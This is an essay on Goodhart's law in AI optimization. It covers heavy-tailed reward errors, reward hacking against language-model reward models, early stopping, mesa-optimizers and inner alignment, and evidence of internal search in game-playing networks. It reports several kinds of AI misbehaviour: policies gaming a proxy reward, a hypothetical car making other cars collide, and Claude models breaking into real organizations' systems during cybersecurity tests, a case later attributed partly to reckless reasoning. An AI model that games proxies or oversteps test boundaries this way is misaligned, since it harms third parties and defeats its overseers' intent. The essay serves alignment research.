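Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four effects. Later work showed that this depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In 2023 the LessWrong post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* modelled optimization as keeping only options whose goal value plus an independent error exceeds a threshold. If the error is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Raising the threshold then keeps improving the expected goal value, without limit if the goal value is unbounded. If the error is heavy-tailed but the goal value is light-tailed, very strong selection can leave the expected goal value no higher than it would be without selection.

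For example, suppose the goal follows a standard normal distribution, and the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. The average goal value is 0 across all options, about 1.3 among those that score above 3, about 0.3 among those above 10, and about 0.03 among those above 100. Almost every score above 10 is due to error, because an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand draws and a goal value above 10 about once in 10²³.

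This result covers only regressional Goodhart, and its assumptions rarely hold exactly. Training a system differs from filtering options by score, and errors are usually not independent of the goal, since ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to judge.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a similar result for reinforcement learning on language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Companies often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high rewards with almost no divergence, while being no more useful than the original model. With the error distribution above, the original model gives an answer overrated by a million or more once in 10¹⁸ replies. A policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 replies raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence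 of only about 0.0003.

They then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with the models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring input in 1 percent of its replies, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, which is far from the catastrophic case. But Kwa and colleagues thought the errors probably weren't independent of the goal, and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

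Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, selection still improves the goal, but a correlation between them changes how quickly. They also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low goal values. In one version, the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². The average goal value is 1 without selection and about 0.0001 among options whose proxy score is above 100. Selecting on the proxy is much worse here than choosing at random, which can't happen if the error is independent of the goal.

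A lighter tail makes this example worse. If the probability is 1/*x*⁴ instead, the average falls to about 0.00000001, because an error that large now requires an even lower goal value. Both versions are heavy-tailed, so this one artificial example shows only that a somewhat lighter tail is not always safer among heavy-tailed errors.

Huiming Zhang and colleagues tested a possible remedy in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps, and made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model. These scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and mostly levelled off with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making particular answers much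 more likely. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to find nonsensical token strings that a reward model overrates, this time without altering the proxy's scores.

Raising the scores to a power (while keeping their signs) doesn't change their order, so best-of-*n* sampling would choose the same answers, since it uses only the ranking. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores, so a few enormous ones can dominate it. Even within selection, how much heavy tails affect a method depends on how it uses the proxy.

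### When to stop optimizing

All of these results concern single answers, whose reward doesn't depend on a changing environment. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied small artificial worlds in which each action affects what the agent faces next, including grids, a cliff the agent could slip off, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each world they paired a true reward with proxies at various distances from it, and optimized the proxies with increasing pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The drop was smaller for agents that gave little weight to future rewards.

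Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides. An optimizer that follows the steepest increase in the proxy reward moves in a straight line until it reaches a side. It then has to move along that side, and the true reward may fall as it does.

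In a two-dimensional version, the goal is *y* and the proxy is *x* + *y*. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, and *x* + 2*y* can't exceed 15. Starting from zero, the optimizer increases both equally until it reaches (5, 5), where the goal is 5 and the proxy is 10. After that, it can raise the proxy only by giving up one unit of *y* for every two units of *x* it gains. It finishes at (15, 0), where the proxy is 15 and the goal is 0. Garrabrant's circle works in much the same way.

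Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for early stopping. It requires an upper bound, *θ*, on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the goal. The optimizer stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin *θ* × length of the proxy's vector.

In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the right-hand side equals 1. The proxy gains about 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to (5, 5), but would gain only 0.45 per unit beyond that point. The optimizer therefore stops at (5, 5) and keeps a goal value of 5.

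The rule is cautious because it has to protect every goal within the angle. If the goal were *x* instead of *y*, the angle would be the same and the optimizer would still stop at 5, although continuing would have reached 15. In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the bound on the angle is too low, the rule may give no protection. The rule doesn't count training steps, which fits Manheim's view that a long search is not in itself a warning sign.

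The policies in these worlds are controllers, but Karwowski and colleagues found them by selection. They computed the policies with value iteration, an algorithm that works from a complete description of the world, and they could restart whenever they liked. Their results therefore show how a proxy can lead people to choose a bad controller, but not how a controller fails while it is running.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for limiting optimization. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Even with less information, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the present level. This is encouraging, but applying the result would require finding that proxy and knowing how tight the constraints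 should be.

### A test that reached the real world

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic did not discuss selection and control, but Manheim's criterion fits the case well. The tests were supposed to be selection, with trials that left the outside world unchanged, but the open connection made them control. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the problem closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised that view and also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

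## Mesa-optimizers as controllers built by selection

Part 4 of Manheim's series is about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that are themselves optimizers. Manheim argued that they are control systems built within selection systems, and that this makes them a significant additional concern for getting an AI to do what its designers intended. He admitted that the argument wasn't yet completely clear to him and promised to replace the post with a link if someone worked out the ideas better.

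In Manheim's account, a base optimizer tries many candidates in a setting, often a simulation, where trials use few resources and have few or no side effects. It then selects one and releases it. The selected system optimizes further on its own, but its actions now change the world around it.

A company might train a self-driving car this way. A crash in the simulator wastes only a little computing time, so the training program can go through millions of them. On the road, the same network makes one journey at a time, and every turn has real consequences. If the selection went wrong, nothing in the car will correct it because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a system's output no longer depends on the base objective (the score the base optimizer used to compare candidates) once training is finished.

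Mesa-optimizers combine the weaknesses Manheim found in selection and control, because a candidate selected by luck or under unusual conditions then acts in situations where people often can't reverse the harm it causes.

The usual analogy for mesa-optimization fits this picture less well. Hubinger and colleagues compare the base optimizer to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who have goals of their own and may decide not to have children. But evolution has no simulator. Every organism is a trial in the real world and changes the conditions for the others. Trials in machine learning typically use few resources, but mesa-optimization doesn't require this.

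### Direct and control mesa-optimizers

Manheim argues that some mesa-optimizers use direct solution. His clearest example is rocket guidance, where engineers find good parameters by simulation and the guidance system then calculates its commands from them.

His other example is a chess program that combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out possible continuations from the current position. The network suggests which continuations to explore and evaluates the resulting positions. Manheim classified the tree search as direct because it only plays moves forward and leaves the evaluation to the network. Any misalignment would then come almost entirely from the selection of the network, unless the programmers had coded the rules of chess incorrectly.

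The label is odd, because a tree search compares many lines of play before choosing a move, and Demski counted it as selection. Manheim conceded that it looks like selection in some respects. But his point about the source of errors still holds. The program has the exact rules of chess, so the network's learned judgement is the part most likely to be wrong.

A direct mesa-optimizer can't evaluate whether the base optimizer should have chosen different parameters. Manheim thought this raised a serious concern about causal Goodhart and expected regime change to be particularly nasty, although his paper with Garrabrant had put regime change under extremal Goodhart. The concern applies to both kinds of Goodhart effect, because a guidance system with fixed parameters keeps using them whether conditions changed on their own or because of something the rocket did.

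He expected control mesa-optimizers to be far worse in this respect, and gave self-driving cars as an example. He also described a partial remedy similar to federated learning, a technique Google uses in which many devices share one model and data from their use helps to update it. Cars could likewise send back data from the road and receive an improved network, which Manheim thought would plausibly reduce misalignment.

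It makes every journey a trial as well. But the correction comes afterwards, so an update may prevent the next crash but can't undo the last one. Updates also correct only failures that appear in the data and that the training objective penalizes.

### Two weak points in the argument

Manheim wrote that mesa-optimizers are always control systems, but a few lines apart he also wrote that some do direct optimization instead. These statements are compatible if "control" describes a system's role and "direct" describes how it works inside. For example, a guidance system may solve equations internally, but it still has to fly one rocket along one path. Similarly, a chess program acts as a controller in the game and searches internally.

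The definition by Hubinger and colleagues depends only on a system's internal workings, since it requires a search. A guidance system that only evaluates formulas is therefore a mesa-optimizer for Manheim but not for them. One of them gave part of the reason in the discussion of *Selection vs Control*. Every agent trained by reinforcement learning has the role of a controller, so a definition based on that role would make it hard to talk about agents that are not optimizers.

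"Always" still seems too strong. A network that searched internally for the shortest way through a maze and printed the route would meet the 2019 definition, but it would affect nothing until somebody followed the route. Manheim's earlier argument about oracles covers some such cases, because people who rely on a system's answers will act on them.

Manheim's argument about goals has a more serious problem. He claimed that a control mesa-optimizer with side effects typically won't share the base optimizer's goal. If the two goals were identical, he reasoned, the base optimizer could run tests without giving up direct control and wouldn't need a mesa-optimizer. Without side effects, the difference wouldn't matter, because the mesa-optimizer could fail without doing harm and start over.

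Manheim's own rocket case is a counterexample, because the engineers want the rocket to stay on its path and give the guidance system that same goal. They need a guidance system because the calculations have to happen in real time during the flight. People often delegate a task because someone else is faster or has information that is only available on the spot, and neither reason implies a difference in goals.

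The way training works better supports his conclusion. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the trained system uses to choose between its own options. Training only finds a mesa-objective that performs well in the training environment. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but not reliably on future data. Manheim came close to this explanation when he remarked that a self-driving car's goal is the trained network's implicit goal, not the training objective.

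### Principals and agents

A base optimizer can fail by producing a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal, and a mesa-optimizer can fail to achieve its own goal. For example, if a car is supposed to go to the station, driving perfectly to the airport would be the first kind of failure, and crashing on the way to the station would be the second.

Manheim compared mesa-optimization to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may have different interests or know different things. Mesa-optimization likewise involves two sets of goals and two models of the world.

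If both models contain the same mistake, the mesa-optimizer inherits the failure. A commenter imagined writing a program to take the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A programmer who makes this mistake may write a program that repeats it. The commenter didn't think this sounded like misalignment. Manheim replied that the programmer's model is misaligned with reality, so the failure lies with the principal even though the program gives the wrong answer.

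For cases where the goals or models differ, Manheim suggested three categories, about which he was even less sure.

A mesa-superoptimizer finds clever ways around the base optimizer's model. Suppose the company's training program counts the car's collisions, and the designers assume that only careful driving can keep the count low. A clever enough network might learn to swerve so that other cars hit each other instead. Manheim put the classic fear of a runaway superintelligence in this category.

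A mesa-suboptimizer uses a simpler model than the base optimizer and runs into a Goodhart effect that the base optimizer could have avoided. It might treat something as constant that varies in the base optimizer's model. For example, a car's network might learn a braking rule that works only on dry roads, even though its engineers may know all about ice. At 20 metres per second, a car needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 204 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1.

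A mesa-transoptimizer's goals or model differ from the base optimizer's. The maze agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors has different goals. In the comments, Manheim gave an example of a different model, in which both optimizers have a target of 20 degrees, but the base optimizer uses a thermometer on the wall and the mesa-optimizer uses one on the floor. If the floor is three degrees colder, heating it to 20 degrees brings the air at the wall to 23.

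Manheim concluded that agents with different models can communicate reliably only through object-level claims, such as what a particular thermometer reads. An AI would have to model the world as humans do, or people would have to give it goals and constraints in object-level terms. Using such terms works for temperature, but designers often resort to a proxy because they can't express what they want as something to measure.

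The three categories overlap, since "super" and "sub" compare the quality of two models while "trans" also covers a difference in goals. The car that makes others collide has a better model than its designers. It may also have a different goal, or it may be pursuing exactly the objective they trained it on, in which case the flaw is in how they counted collisions. Hubinger and colleagues separate these possibilities more clearly by defining outer alignment as the match between the programmers' intention and the base objective, and inner alignment as the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A mesa-superoptimizer can cause harm through a failure of either.

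### The size argument

Manheim ended Part 4 with a problem about embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that an agent inside its environment must use a model that fits within that environment, and must also reason about itself. A base optimizer choosing a mesa-optimizer has a similar problem, because its model must include the mesa-optimizer's behaviour. Manheim inferred that the base optimizer has to be "larger" than the mesa-optimizer. That would allow only mesa-suboptimizers, and he doubted that anyone could guarantee it in general.

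A mesa-optimizer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states, so a base optimizer would need *n* bits just to model its exact state. A base optimizer with only *n* bits would have no room left to model the road, the weather or the other cars. It could use a smaller, approximate model of the mesa-optimizer, but then the mesa-optimizer might do something that the model leaves out.

A commenter suggested that size would be less of a problem if the two systems shared parts of their design. A base optimizer that understood its own design could predict a mesa-optimizer of the same design without storing a second description of it. The base optimizer would still have to know what the mesa-optimizer had observed.

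The argument also assumes a base optimizer that makes predictions. Hubinger and colleagues generally have in mind a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent that decides to create another agent. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the network's performance in training. It has no model of how the network will behave after release, so it makes no sense to ask whether that model is large enough. The size argument applies better to the engineers, or to an AI that designs other AIs. Engineers can't follow every calculation in a network with billions of weights, so Manheim's condition already fails for them.

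Manheim planned to write his next post about embedded agency, but it seems never to have appeared. The LessWrong tag page *Selection vs Control* lists only Parts 1 to 4, and he later called the series only partially completed.

### Do trained systems search internally?

How much the definition matters depends partly on how often training produces systems that search internally. If nearly all capable systems do, the 2019 definition will include most of the dangerous ones. Otherwise, it will miss many that Manheim's broader notion of control includes.

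The member of Hubinger's group who replied to Demski expected simple tasks to produce controllers without search and complicated tasks to require some search. He thought a rocket might fly to a given target by formula, but he would have been somewhat surprised if formulas were enough for one that had to pick its own target and evade countermeasures. As evidence against his view, he mentioned that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well without any search built into their design. He doubted that they had learned to search internally, but didn't find it implausible.

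Demski thought the claim was possible but extremely unclear, partly because nobody had a good definition of search. He asked whether a program that uses the fast Fourier transform, a sophisticated method for splitting a signal into frequencies, would count.

In August 2020 Demski returned to the question in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. He was responding to a report that agents trained by reinforcement learning had learned to learn. Their performance kept improving after researchers froze the weights, so the improvement had to come from changes in the network's activity. He suggested that an inner learning process might arise because the outer one gets too little reward to learn from, or adjusts too slowly.

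He initially treated this as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. A commenter objected that the experiments seemed to involve bandit problems, in which any good agent tries several slot machines and then sticks with the best. An agent has to respond to what it observes, as a Pong program responds to the ball's position, so the commenter considered the results almost no evidence of internal search. Demski later described the evidence as small, although thinking about it had still made him expect inner alignment problems to be more frequent.

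His weather example shows that the question is hard to settle because there is no obvious point at which a new optimizer appears inside a network. If rainy days always come in pairs, the network can learn that. If rain makes more rain likely, a single rainy day changes the network's forecast, which looks a little like learning from one example. If the pattern itself keeps changing, the network has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and its model begins to resemble a general learning algorithm.

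Demski described a similar continuum for search in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021). It runs from brute-force search through heuristic search, iterative techniques such as Newton's method, calculus, and decision trees to lookup tables. Manheim's direct solution falls near the middle. Demski proposed that the inner alignment problem include the whole range, because equally effective systems are equally concerning if they have the same consequences.

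The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this would include any highly competent policy. Demski then wanted to exclude completely myopic systems, such as a question-answering system that doesn't steer the world in any direction, though he wasn't sure how to define this. He also acknowledged that what happens inside a system can matter, because a system with no explicit representation of a goal may make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but there is little reason to expect them all to be in the same direction.

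Demski is right that victims of a harmful system won't care about its algorithm, but engineers have to. They can't observe the consequences in advance, so they need some basis for predicting how the system will behave outside its training conditions.

It is hard to find out whether a network searches. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) gave several reasons to doubt that transformers, the networks behind most language models, perform search. Within a single pass, information moves only upward through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a search can take. To use the same routine several times in a pass, a transformer has to learn it separately in different layers.

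But a network might also search through something other than complete solutions. A chess player can look for threats that every good plan has to deal with, and researchers who check only for candidate moves would miss this. Reading information out of a network can also be misleading, because a tool that seems to detect "king safety" may be responding to the number of pieces on the board. NicholasKees and janus therefore recommended experiments that change something inside the network and observe the effect, but warned that it is hard to change one concept without disturbing others.

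### Planning in game-playing networks

Researchers have since done such experiments on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with a tree search. They studied only the network, which can propose a move without the search.

Jenner and colleagues studied the network in 2024, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) summarizes their method. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering future moves. They then replaced parts of the network's internal activity and measured how its output changed. Replacing the activity at squares to which pieces would move later in the correct line had unusually large effects. The network therefore uses information about future moves when it chooses the present one.

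Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines instead of just one, which makes the process look more like search. But the behaviour varied greatly from position to position. Because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, their results don't establish how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

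*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles where the network seems to find the solution in its middle layers and then abandon it. According to the paper, the look-ahead still works, but learned priors (general preferences for certain kinds of moves) override it.

This weakens the argument that the member of Hubinger's group gave for defining mesa-optimizers by search, which was that a searching system would keep pursuing its objective on unfamiliar inputs. The chess network shows that a system can look ahead successfully and then do something else. An engineer who knows that a system searches still doesn't know whether the search will determine its behaviour.

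The evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is in some ways stronger. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a model of the game or a planning algorithm. They looked for concepts in its internal activity that would be useful for planning, examined how it formed plans from them, and found that altering the plans changed its behaviour.

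The agent began to form plans at about the same time in training as it began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Bush and colleagues found that its planning method strongly resembles a parallelized bidirectional search, which works forward from the current position and backward from the goal.

Here selection produced a controller that contains something very much like a search, although nobody built one in. This is close to the arrangement Manheim described, except that the agent acts in a game. But chess and Sokoban are favourable cases, because both have exact rules and reward planning. The 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, which is not the same as a represented plan.

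A language model can do some of its planning outside the network by writing out its reasoning. This can get around the limit on steps in a single pass, because the text it has written becomes input for the next pass. The model can propose a plan in words, find a fault and try another. If it then uses a computer to carry out the plan, it is a controller whose search is at least partly visible. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.
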